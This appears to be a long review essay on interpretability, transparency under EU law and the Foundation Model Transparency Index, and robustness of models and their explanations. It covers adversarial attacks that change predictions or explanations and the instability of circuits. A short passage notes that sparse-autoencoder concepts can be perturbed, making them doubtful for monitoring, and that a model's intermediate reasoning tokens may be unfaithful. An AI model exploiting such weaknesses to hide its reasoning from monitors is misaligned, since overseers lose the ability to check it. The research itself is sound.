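The main argument for a single definition is that it would let researchers compare methods. If every paper means something different by interpretability, nobody can tell whether a new method is better than an old one. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, try to fix this with a common framework for judging any interpretation by its predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy to a human audience. Predictive accuracy concerns the model's predictions, and descriptive accuracy is roughly what Markus and colleagues call fidelity. A single definition would also help with regulation, since a company can hardly comply with a duty whose main term has several meanings. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite fairness and privacy as precedents, where formal criteria allowed rigorous research to flourish.

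Fairness is a weaker precedent than it looks, because researchers formalised several criteria for it rather than one. *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices* notes that some of these criteria exclude each other under certain circumstances. The field made progress by defining each criterion precisely, without agreeing on one definition of fairness.

Lipton argues against treating interpretability as a single concept because different notions of it can rank the same models in opposite orders. The common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is true of algorithmic transparency. But to match a deep network's performance, a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs, which make it lose decomposability. The network can use raw inputs that people recognise, and its learned representations give some post-hoc methods more information to use. Which model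 is more interpretable depends on the notion chosen. Lipton therefore asks that every claim about interpretability specify a definition, and that papers offering post-hoc explanations state a clear objective and show evidence of meeting it.

Combining the different notions into a single score would require somebody to decide how much simulatability is worth a given loss of decomposability. An engineer looking for faults would presumably decide differently from an applicant who wants to contest a refusal. Murdoch and colleagues' framework avoids this problem by keeping three criteria and making one of them relative to an audience. This makes it closer to Lipton's position than the phrase "common framework" suggests.

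Lipton seems to be right that "interpretable" needs a specific definition when somebody has to check the claim. A requirement that a loan model be "interpretable" is too vague to test. A better requirement might be that a loan officer with ten minutes and a copy of the model can correctly predict its decision for nine out of ten applicants. The three-level tree would probably pass, and the linear model with 10,000 inputs would almost certainly fail. ISO/IEC's umbrella term is still a reasonable choice for organising a standard or searching the literature.

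## Transparency: disclosing a system and understanding it

A system can have transparency, in the sense of disclosure, without interpretability, or the reverse. For example, a loan officer who can predict a scoring model's decision for nine out of ten applicants understands the model well, but the bank may not have told the applicants that it uses one.

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its language model DeepSeek-R1. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model, modify it and read its hundreds of billions of weights, but it is still as opaque as the bank's network. Researchers have worked out what some parts of such models do, but nobody, including the companies that train them, has a full account.

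For the opposite case, suppose the bank replaces its neural network with a scorecard of ten lines. Each missed payment adds 15 points, debts larger than a year's income add 20, more than five years in the current job subtracts 10, and so on. The bank refuses anyone with more than 50 points. An employee can score an applicant in a minute and say which lines led to a refusal. But the bank keeps the scorecard secret because it fears that applicants would adjust their forms to suit it, so a refused applicant learns only the result.

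Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, draw a similar distinction using definitions from the Royal Society. Transparency is how accessible a system's internal mechanics, training and prediction process are to a user, and interpretability is whether users understand the principles behind the system. They conclude that a model "need not be entirely transparent to be interpretable". By their standard, publishing a model's weights is only a partial disclosure, because a perfectly transparent system would come with all its source code and training data. They argue that users cannot validate a model independently without the data.

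Outsiders need some access to a system before they can understand it, even if it is only permission to send the queries that LIME requires. How much they learn from that access depends on how interpretable the system is. If the bank published its scorecard, most applicants could understand it within minutes, but they would learn nothing useful from the weights of a neural network.

### Transparency and explicability in the EU guidelines

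In the European Commission's summary of its expert group's transparency requirement, the data, the system and the business model should all be transparent. The requirement has three parts:

- Traceability means keeping records from which someone can reconstruct how a decision came about. The bank's records would show which past loans the model learned from, which version scored the applicant and what estimate it gave.
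- Explainability means explaining the system and its decisions in a way that suits the person concerned.
- Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and what it can and cannot do.

Only explainability requires anyone to understand the system. The bank could achieve the other two by keeping good records and providing an honest leaflet, whatever kind of model it used.

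The full guidelines link this requirement closely to the principle of explicability, which calls for transparent processes, open communication about a system's purpose and capabilities, and decisions that are explainable as far as possible. The group accepts that it is not always possible to explain why a black box produced a particular output. In such cases it relies instead on traceability, auditability and communication, and the degree of explicability needed depends on the context and on how serious an error would be. Disclosure can therefore partly substitute for understanding. A refused loan is serious for the applicant, so a bank that gave her records and leaflets instead of an explanation would have to argue that these were enough, and the guidelines give no threshold for deciding whether they were.

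### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The guidelines are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is law. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If the bank buys its neural network from a software company, that company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the applicant is an affected person. If the bank builds the network itself, it is both provider and deployer.

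| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, paragraph 1 | Provider | Deployer | A design that lets the deployer interpret outputs and use them appropriately | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, paragraphs 2 and 3 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the system's role and of the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect yet |

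The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions must contain, including the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, foreseeable risks, planned changes, measures for human oversight and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. Documentation can satisfy this duty to supply instructions. But paragraph 1 is about design, and documentation could not satisfy it if the system's output had no stable relation to risk.

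But the bank only has to be able to interpret the output, which takes much less than understanding the model. A good manual would explain that about half of applicants with an estimate of 0.5 go on to default, and warn against using the estimate for business loans. The officer could then interpret the estimate and use it appropriately, even though the network stayed opaque. This is close to interpretability in NIST's sense, the meaning of an output in context. The provider must also describe the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". For a system with well-calibrated estimates, good documentation could probably satisfy most of Article 13, and perhaps all of it.

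Others expect more from providers. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) studied the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. They read the instructions for use as an explanation given before the system runs. They also read Article 14 on human oversight, which mentions "interpretation tools and methods", as requiring explanations after a decision. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, presents explainability techniques as contributing to the transparency required by paragraph 1, which makes them useful but not necessarily compulsory.

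According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the applicant can obtain from the bank "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

A general manual cannot meet this duty, because the explanation has to be about the applicant's own case, but a record of her case might. The bank could tell her that the model estimated her risk at 0.5, that the bank refuses anyone above 0.2, and that an officer confirmed the refusal after checking her payslips. This accurately describes the system's role. It arguably also covers the main elements of the decision, since the decision is the bank's and Article 86 does not mention the model's inner workings. But it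 may not be "meaningful", because if the officer followed the estimate, the applicant still does not know what counted against her. The bank could tell her exactly if it used the ten-line scorecard, but with the network it would have to rely on a post-hoc explanation that might not be faithful.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. In 2023 Gyevnar and colleagues reported that scholars still disputed whether this amounted to a right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually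 applied to their data, and that disclosing a complex formula is not enough because it is not an intelligible explanation.

Article 86 therefore mainly covers cases where a person makes the decision with a system's help. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right.

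### When the duties start

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk AI. Under the amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, including Article 13, apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU product-safety law.

Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, which the postponement does not cover, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an unofficial copy of the text, still gives 2 August 2026 as its date. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed sections. The amended Article 111 also suggests that the right has little effect so far. It exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date from everything in the Act except its bans, unless their design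 changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

An applicant refused in December 2026 would therefore struggle to rely on Article 86, although she might still have a claim under the GDPR. The bank could keep its current network exempt from these duties even after 2027 by leaving its design unchanged.

The secret scorecard might fall outside the Act's disclosure duty for a different reason. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. If the bank's staff chose the points by hand, the scorecard arguably infers nothing and so is not an AI system. The bank could then have no duty of disclosure under the Act for the most interpretable model in these examples, though the GDPR would still cover fully automated refusals.

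### Is transparency more than explanation?

Gyevnar and colleagues argue that explanation methods supply only part of the transparency the Act requires, and they call the difference the "transparency gap". In law, they say, transparency is a means to accountability, human rights and other goals, whereas explainable AI researchers treat it as a technical property worth having for its own sake.

They divide the Act's requirements into user-empowering transparency, which helps people operate a system and interpret its outputs, and compliance-oriented transparency, which helps show that the provider has followed the rules. LIME may help a loan officer with the first, but it cannot show an inspector how the provider collected the training data, what tests it ran or how it manages risks. The researchers also observe that explainable AI has largely neglected datasets, on which the Act has detailed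 rules.

Two other duties in the Act support this argument, because neither requires anyone to understand how a system works. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, from Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, explains that Article 49 requires high-risk systems to be registered in a public database. Article 50, which the European Commission says has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with AI. If the bank put a chatbot on its website, visitors would have to be able to tell that they were talking to AI.

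The claim about scope is convincing, but the contrast between means and ends is exaggerated. Doshi-Velez and Kim, for instance, wanted interpretability largely to check for safety and fairness, and Lipton asked researchers to state what their explanations were for. Gyevnar and colleagues themselves acknowledge work on explanations designed around people's needs.

They also note that an explanation tool may itself meet the Act's definition of an AI system, and that it is unclear whether changing the tool would count as a substantial modification of the system it explains. If it did, the software company might have to recertify the scoring system just to replace LIME with a better method, even though every estimate stayed the same, and so would have a reason to keep the worse explanations.

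Many computer scientists, including Lipton, use "transparency" to mean interpretability. Gyevnar and colleagues note that the two concepts coincide if one looks only at the algorithm. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses transparency as a broader term covering both interpretability and explainability, and defines it as the "accessibility and understandability" of a system's internal mechanisms and decision processes to people without a technical background. Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor the secret scorecard meets this definition, because people cannot understand the first and are not allowed to see the second.

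Teodorescu and colleagues complain that the Act uses transparency, explainability and interpretability interchangeably, and argue that the resulting liability risk would deter investment. They are right that the wording is vague, because Article 13 does not say how much transparency is enough. But its first paragraph does use the words differently, since the provider makes the system's operation transparent so that the deployer can interpret the output. Under their own definition, a regulator told only that a system is "not transparent" would not know whether the provider should publish more or build a simpler model.

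### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts

Rozario and Čevora consider transparency the only one of the three properties that can be measured objectively. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an attempt to measure it for companies that develop foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, that can serve many purposes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with a point for each indicator that a company's disclosures satisfied.

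Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data sources, data workers' pay, computing power and energy. Thirty cover the model and its release, including its size, evaluations and known risks. The other 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, what the developer forbids and how it reports incidents.

The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the fall since 2024 may come from stricter scoring, since the team changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 and withheld them in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*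 reports that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their training data, their models' risks or their steps to reduce those risks.

The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into the exercise. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the team compiled the other six. The models were 2025 flagships, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what these companies disclose now.

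Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives only one point directly for publishing a model's weights. The five companies with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without, but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26. An outsider can inspect every weight in DeepSeek-R1 and still lack most of the information the index covers.

None of the 100 indicators measures whether anybody understands how the model works. The closest is "deeper model properties", which requires a detailed description of the architecture. Such a description would show how the developer arranged the network's layers, but not what the trained weights do. A developer earns the point for another indicator by letting users see the intermediate tokens, the text a model generates on the way to its answer. That text can look like reasons for the answer, but the developer gets the point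 whether or not it is faithful to the underlying calculation.

A company could therefore score 100 with a model that nobody understands. Wan and colleagues designed the index to measure companies' practices, in the interests of corporate governance, competition and reducing harm, so this isn't a mistake. The team could bring the index closer to measuring understanding by adding an indicator for whether developers publish their findings about their models' internal workings.

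### Why accountability is said to depend on transparency

Accountability means that somebody answers for a system and its results. The Commission's summary of the guidelines includes auditability, which lets people assess a system's algorithms, data and design, and accessible redress for those affected. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives its user good reasons to accept an output, from an accountable one, which makes it possible to assign blame if the output turns out to be wrong.

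The argument that accountability requires transparency is mainly about who has the information. To challenge a refusal, the applicant needs to know that the bank used a model, what the model contributed and what was wrong with the result. The bank and its software supplier hold nearly all of this. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that obscure algorithms leave people unable to challenge unfair or erroneous decisions, and let the companies using them operate without adequate scrutiny. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) likewise calls explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or taking legal action.

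Documents are often enough to assign responsibility without looking inside the network. If the instructions warned that the estimates were unreliable for self-employed people and the bank used them for those people anyway, the bank is at fault. The supplier is at fault if it knew of the problem and left it out of the instructions.

The disclosure also doesn't have to be public. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can order the operators it supervises to provide access to their systems and explain them, and can fine those who refuse. National authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authorities. Similarly, the bank could show its scorecard to a regulator and hide it from applicants. It would then be accountable to the regulator, but an applicant would have to rely on the regulator to notice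 any mistake in her case.

The law could arguably hold companies responsible without much transparency, by making the bank compensate everyone it wrongly refuses, however its model works. Applicants would then need less information, but somebody would still have to show that a refusal was wrong. Transparency is also not enough to ensure accountability. Gyevnar and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that the law might permit poor automated decisions as long as people receive some explanation, even one they cannot use to contest the result.

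Interpretability matters for accountability when the fault is in what the model has learned. Suppose the network refuses people because of their postcode, and the supplier has never noticed. The supplier could publish the network's weights, test results and complete logs without anyone learning the reason for the refusals, because finding it would require someone to analyse the model.

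## Robustness: stable models and stable explanations

Robustness is a model's ability to keep performing when inputs or circumstances change. For example, a network that refuses loans based on postcode may do well on the bank's old records but badly on new applicants. Robustness covers accidental problems as well as deliberate attacks. The accidental problems described in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) include health monitors that lose a sensor and study participants who label the same activity differently.

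Most work connecting robustness with interpretability concerns small, deliberate changes to inputs. It often merges the question of whether robust models are easier to interpret with the question of whether explanations are themselves robust, meaning that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. The answers can differ, because a model with very stable outputs can have explanations that change abruptly.

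### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Let L(θ; x, y) be the loss, which measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about an input x whose correct answer is y. Starting from a real input x₀, the attacker looks for

x† = argmax L(θ; x, y), over all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

This is the input with the highest loss within a distance ε of the original. Under a common choice of distance, each feature can change by up to ε.

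Under the toy loan formula from earlier, an applicant with average income (a = 0) and slightly high debt and missed payments (d = m = 0.2) has z = −1.30 and an estimated risk of 0.214, so the bank refuses her. She would in fact default. Suppose she can misstate each feature by 0.1 standard deviations. The gradient shows that reporting more income, less debt and fewer missed payments would lower her estimated risk. If she reports a = d = m = 0.1, z falls to −1.46 and the estimate to 0.188, and the bank lends to her.

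With three features, this works only for applicants close to the limit of 0.2. But an image has thousands of pixels, and many tiny changes that push the output in the same direction can add up to a large one. Attackers usually find these changes by projected gradient descent. They repeatedly take a small step that increases the loss and, whenever a step takes the input outside the range ε allows, move back to the nearest permitted input.

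The usual defence is adversarial training, which looks for the parameters that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the training data and δ is the attacker's change. In practice, the computer finds a bad change for each training example, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples, and repeats.

This takes more computing time and can also reduce accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves the loss of accuracy for a simple artificial task. One feature agrees with the correct answer 95% of the time, and many others are each very weakly correlated with it. With 10,000 weak features, each with an average signal of 0.03 and random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a classifier can exceed 99% accuracy. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse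 the signal in all the weak ones. Any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without an attack.

In this example, the robust classifier is also much easier to understand because it uses one feature, while the accurate one combines thousands. This is some reason to expect robust models to be more interpretable in general, but real networks may not behave the same way.

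### Whether robust models are easier to interpret

Tsipras and colleagues trained ordinary and robust networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each input pixel. The plots looked like noise for the ordinary networks, but for the robust ones they followed edges and other features that people notice, with no processing except scaling and clipping.

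They also attacked the networks with changes much larger than those used in training. An ordinary network's adversarial examples looked like noisy versions of the original photograph, while a robust network's often looked like a different kind of object. Their explanation is that adversarial training forces the network to ignore tiny changes to pixels, as people do. They described the experiments as "only exploratory".

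Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) had already trained networks with a penalty on large gradients in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, and found that the networks became more robust and their gradients more readable. In their pictures, adversarial training helped only slightly by comparison. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argues that highly robust networks generally have more readable gradients, however they are trained.

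More robustness is not always better, though. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, report a trade-off between the readability of gradients and test accuracy. They say that robust models have more readable gradients because those gradients stay closer to the set of realistic images. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares gradients with the direction in which an image becomes more probable. The two became more similar as robustness increased to an intermediate level, then less similar.

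A robust network is more interpretable only in the narrow sense that its gradients make better pictures. It has as many weights as an ordinary network, and nobody can work through it by hand. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey broadly sympathetic to the idea, notes that claims about alignment with human vision rest mostly on such visualisations. A picture of a dog's outline looks like a good reason to answer "dog" whether or not the network used the outline. *EvalAttAI* (2023) likewise separates the visual plausibility of robust models' explanations from their faithfulness, which is harder to measure.

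In tests on image benchmarks and artificial data, *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) found gradients more faithful for adversarially trained models than for standard ones. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) used a stricter kind of explanation, a set of pixels that guarantees the prediction as long as the other pixels change by no more than a fixed amount. On correctly classified digits, these explanations were 27.64% smaller for an adversarially trained network than for its standard counterpart.

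One reason for the difference may be that an ordinary network's gradients need not closely reflect its behaviour. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), a paper on image generation, cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. Adversarial training limits such changes because its attacks depend on the gradients. For images, then, robust models seem to give better gradients, at least up to a moderate level of robustness.

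The evidence for text is much weaker. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) measured how faithful explanations for text classifiers were before and after adversarial training, and a large set of experiments with the language models BERT and RoBERTa showed no easily discernible pattern in the differences. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, says more broadly that other kinds of data lack the alignment found in images, though much of the support cited comes from papers that demonstrate attacks on text and speech systems.

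The result might not transfer to other kinds of data because, by Tsipras and colleagues' own explanation, it depends on a set of changes that people naturally ignore. In photographs, these are small changes to pixels. The equivalent for a sentence is less obvious, since one word can reverse the meaning. For loan applications, perception is hardly relevant. Training the bank's network to ignore changes of 0.1 standard deviations in debt assumes that such a difference doesn't matter, and the bank would need to check that assumption against its lending records.

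A few experiments test whether making a model more interpretable also makes it more robust. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness* trained image classifiers to have gradients that look meaningful to people, and they became more robust than ordinary classifiers. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) studied models that predict the emotion in a piece of music. One was a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates properties that people have named and then computes its answer from those alone. Without adversarial training, it tended to make much smaller errors under attack than the black-box models. This is encouraging for non-visual data, but the result covers only one type of model and one task.

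### Attacks on explanations

Whatever model the bank uses, it may also want its explanations to stay put when nothing important has changed. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that explanations of image classifiers often don't. They looked for a change δ that solves

argmax over δ of D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted label

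where I(x) is the explanation of input x, D measures how different two explanations are, and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel changes by more than ε. An ordinary attacker wants to change the prediction. This one keeps the prediction and changes the explanation.

The experiments used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small pretrained network. Three attribution methods produced the explanations: the simple gradient, integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual image) and DeepLIFT (which passes contribution scores back through the layers). Each attack took 300 small steps. One version reduced the scores of the pixels that had mattered most, another moved the centre of the highlighted area as far as possible, and a third shifted the scores towards a chosen region.

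Even when random noise raised or lowered each pixel by 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Deliberate attacks changed the explanations far more. After one attack, the network still recognised a trailer truck in a photograph, but the explanation highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the most robust method, but the attacks changed its explanations too.

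A method that explains predictions by influential training examples did no better. On 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, an attack of the same size pushed an average of three of the five most influential training images out of the top five. In one case, the most influential images for a sunflower photograph changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident that the photograph showed a sunflower.

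This attack is possible because a deep network's score is curved. If S(x) is the score for a class, a small change δ to the input changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of S. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient is the same everywhere and the attack fails. Deep networks also have very many inputs, and small changes to many of them can add up to a large change in the gradient.

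The models in these experiments are now outdated, but Ghorbani and colleagues make a point that still matters. The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity both before and after the attack, and the explanations differ because the network behaves differently at the two inputs. The paper therefore does not prove that attribution methods are broken, although some readers cite it that way.

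### A faithful explanation can be unstable

The same point holds for a much smaller model. Suppose a bank scores each applicant by max(a, b), where a is now a risk rating based on debt and b is one based on missed payments. An applicant with ratings (0.51, 0.50) and another with (0.50, 0.51) both score 0.51.

For the applicant with the higher debt rating, a tiny change in the debt rating (a) changes the score by the same amount and a tiny change in the missed-payments rating (b) does nothing, so the gradient is (1, 0). For the other applicant, it is (0, 1). A shift of 0.01 in each rating moves the entire attribution from debt to missed payments, and both attributions are exactly right.

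An explanation can be unstable and still be correct, because a model can reach the same output in different ways for two almost identical inputs. The formula does this when it uses debt for one applicant and missed payments for the other. The usual argument that an unstable explanation must be a bad one wrongly assumes that the model is doing the same thing in both cases. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* makes the more general point that any correct explanation of an unstable model must be unstable too, while an explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly stable and worthless.

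The score in this example is very stable, since changing each rating by 0.01 can never change it by more than 0.01. Only the explanation is unstable, because the rating that determines the score can change abruptly. A model can therefore be robust in the usual sense and still have no stable local explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues found something similar in real networks, where the changes that most affect an explanation can be unrelated to those that most affect the prediction.

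Averaging the gradient over many random points near each applicant would give a more stable attribution. If the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the attributions become about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), which are nearly equal and accurately describe the neighbourhood. But the applicant at (0.51, 0.50) could wrongly conclude from them that improving her missed-payments rating alone would lower her score. The original gradient isn't much more useful to her, since improving her debt rating lowers the score by only 0.01 before the missed-payments rating starts to determine it.

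This conflict may be unavoidable for some purposes. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, reports that robust explanation methods cannot also be recourse-sensitive, which roughly means that they show people what to change to get a different decision. The best explanation of the max model is probably "the score is the larger of the two ratings". It is true of both applicants and shows each of them what to change. But it describes the whole model, and nobody has such a sentence for a large network.

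Unstable explanations are a problem for people who have to use them. A loan officer who gives opposite reasons to two nearly identical applicants will have trouble defending either reason. Instability is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the fault is in the explanation method or the model.

### Criteria for a robust explanation

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, try to say exactly what a robust explanation is. They start from the difficulty that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against, so consistency has to serve as the test. Let z be an input together with its output, and X(z) the explanation a method gives for it. Their main criteria are:

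- **Similar cases, similar explanations:** if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε, then d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < δ.
- **Different cases, different explanations:** if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > ε′, then d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) > δ′.
- **Agreement between methods:** d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε, where X̂ is another method with the same goal and φ converts its output into a comparable form.

Here d′ measures the distance between cases and d the distance between explanations, and the tolerances depend on the context. A method must pass the tests on its own before its agreement with other methods counts. Schuster and Boge also require methods to disagree when the cases differ, since methods that always agree may share a fault.

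Schuster and Boge's most valuable addition is the requirement that different cases receive different explanations. Many researchers treat robustness as similarity alone, which an explanation that never changes would satisfy. Schuster and Boge use their criterion to interpret an earlier experiment in which several attribution methods produced very similar pictures for a trained network and an untrained one with random weights. Since these pictures barely depend on whether the network has been trained, we can't learn much from them about what it learned.

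The max model is a problem for the similarity criterion. Its gradient is (1, 0) on one side of the line a = b and (0, 1) on the other, and these are √2 apart. Two applicants on opposite sides of the line can be arbitrarily close together, so the gradient fails the criterion however small ε is, unless δ is so large that every explanation of this model passes. Schuster and Boge hold that explanations which fail their criteria "cannot be considered reliable", but that claim is too strong for this model.

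The similarity criterion could be relaxed to hold with high probability rather than always, as the different-cases criterion already is. If applicants' ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 1, changes of up to 0.01 in each rating could flip the attribution for only about 4% of applicants. The bank could accept the method and flag those cases. Relaxing the criterion would do little for networks like those Ghorbani and colleagues tested, where even random noise led the explanation to mark mostly different pixels as important.

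Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency does not ensure correctness, and they leave open how strongly meeting the criteria correlates with correctness. Their study is conceptual, with no new experiments.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the more ambitious argument that robustness should help researchers find faithful explanations. Several interpretations may fit the same behaviour, and those that stop holding under new conditions can be discarded. In their example, a translation model is trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One of its neurons leads it to use the masculine Spanish article "el". The neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and a sentence about a female doctor could show which, while sentences like those in the training data cannot.

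Robustness here means that a claim about the model stays true on new inputs, not that a list of scores stays the same. The max model is not a counterexample to this definition. "Debt determines the score" is true of one applicant and false of the other, while "the larger rating determines the score" is true of everyone, so testing on new inputs favours the better explanation. The test is not conclusive, because two rival claims can both hold until somebody thinks of an input that separates them. Lee and colleagues accept this and call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient for acting on an interpretation.

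### Language models and circuits

In some research on language models from 2025 and 2026, one can tell whether the model or the explanation method is unstable. The clearest case concerns sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite a language model's activations, the numbers its units produce, as a combination of a few features that researchers can label with concepts. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that tiny changes to the input could alter the concepts in most of the scenarios they tested, without notably affecting the language model's own activations. This is the reverse of the max example. The explanation changed although the model did almost the same thing, so the fault was in the method. Li and colleagues doubt that such concepts are suitable for monitoring without further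 processing.

The circuits found in a model can also change with the data used to find them. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that is meant to explain one behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits repeatedly in the same models, using a fresh sample of the data each time. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Under one common form of resampling, the average index was 0.561, so on average about 44% of the connections found in a pair of circuits appeared in only one of them. Circuits were less stable in larger models.

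The model did not change between searches, so the variation must come from the sampling and the search, perhaps because several circuits describe the behaviour about equally well. The circuits found this way also reproduced the models' behaviour worst. A published diagram from a single search may therefore reflect that search as much as the model.

Newer methods reduce the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, which found more consistent circuits across samples than the older method and was about as faithful. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on many randomly reduced versions of the data and includes a component only if it turns up often enough, abstaining on borderline cases. In 40 runs on each of 100 ImageNet classes, its circuits were highly stable.

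Some of the variation comes from the models themselves. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also found that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so mixing the templates would average over real differences. In other cases a circuit barely changes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied how a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". When the wording changed, the contribution of the most important component rose only from 1.02 to 1.07.

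Stability also depends on how finely one describes the model. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compared circuits found with different samples and found that their connections overlapped only partly, with Jaccard indices of 0.58 to 0.77. When the same circuits were combined into directions for adjusting the model's behaviour, the directions were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.90 to 0.97 out of 1. The stability of these directions is what matters for adjusting behaviour.

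Rewording is a harder test to interpret, because it changes the input. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) used SHAP, an attribution method from game theory, on classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative. For BERT on one set of test sentences, paraphrasing lowered the average stability score from 0.110 to 0.095, and explanations became less stable even when the predicted label stayed the same. This could be a fault in SHAP or a real difference in how BERT processes the two versions. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found similar shifts in its own attribution method across reworded prompts and describes them as real changes in what the output depends on. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence, because a researcher could say the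 same about any unstable method.

Labels can help show whether an explanation that changed also got worse. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tries to identify which turns of a conversation led a language model to give an unsafe answer, and scores the result against labelled evidence. Paraphrasing the user's turns while keeping the labels reduced the score for finding the right turns from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100, so the explanations got worse by the standard of those labels.

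### Using interpretation to find spurious cues

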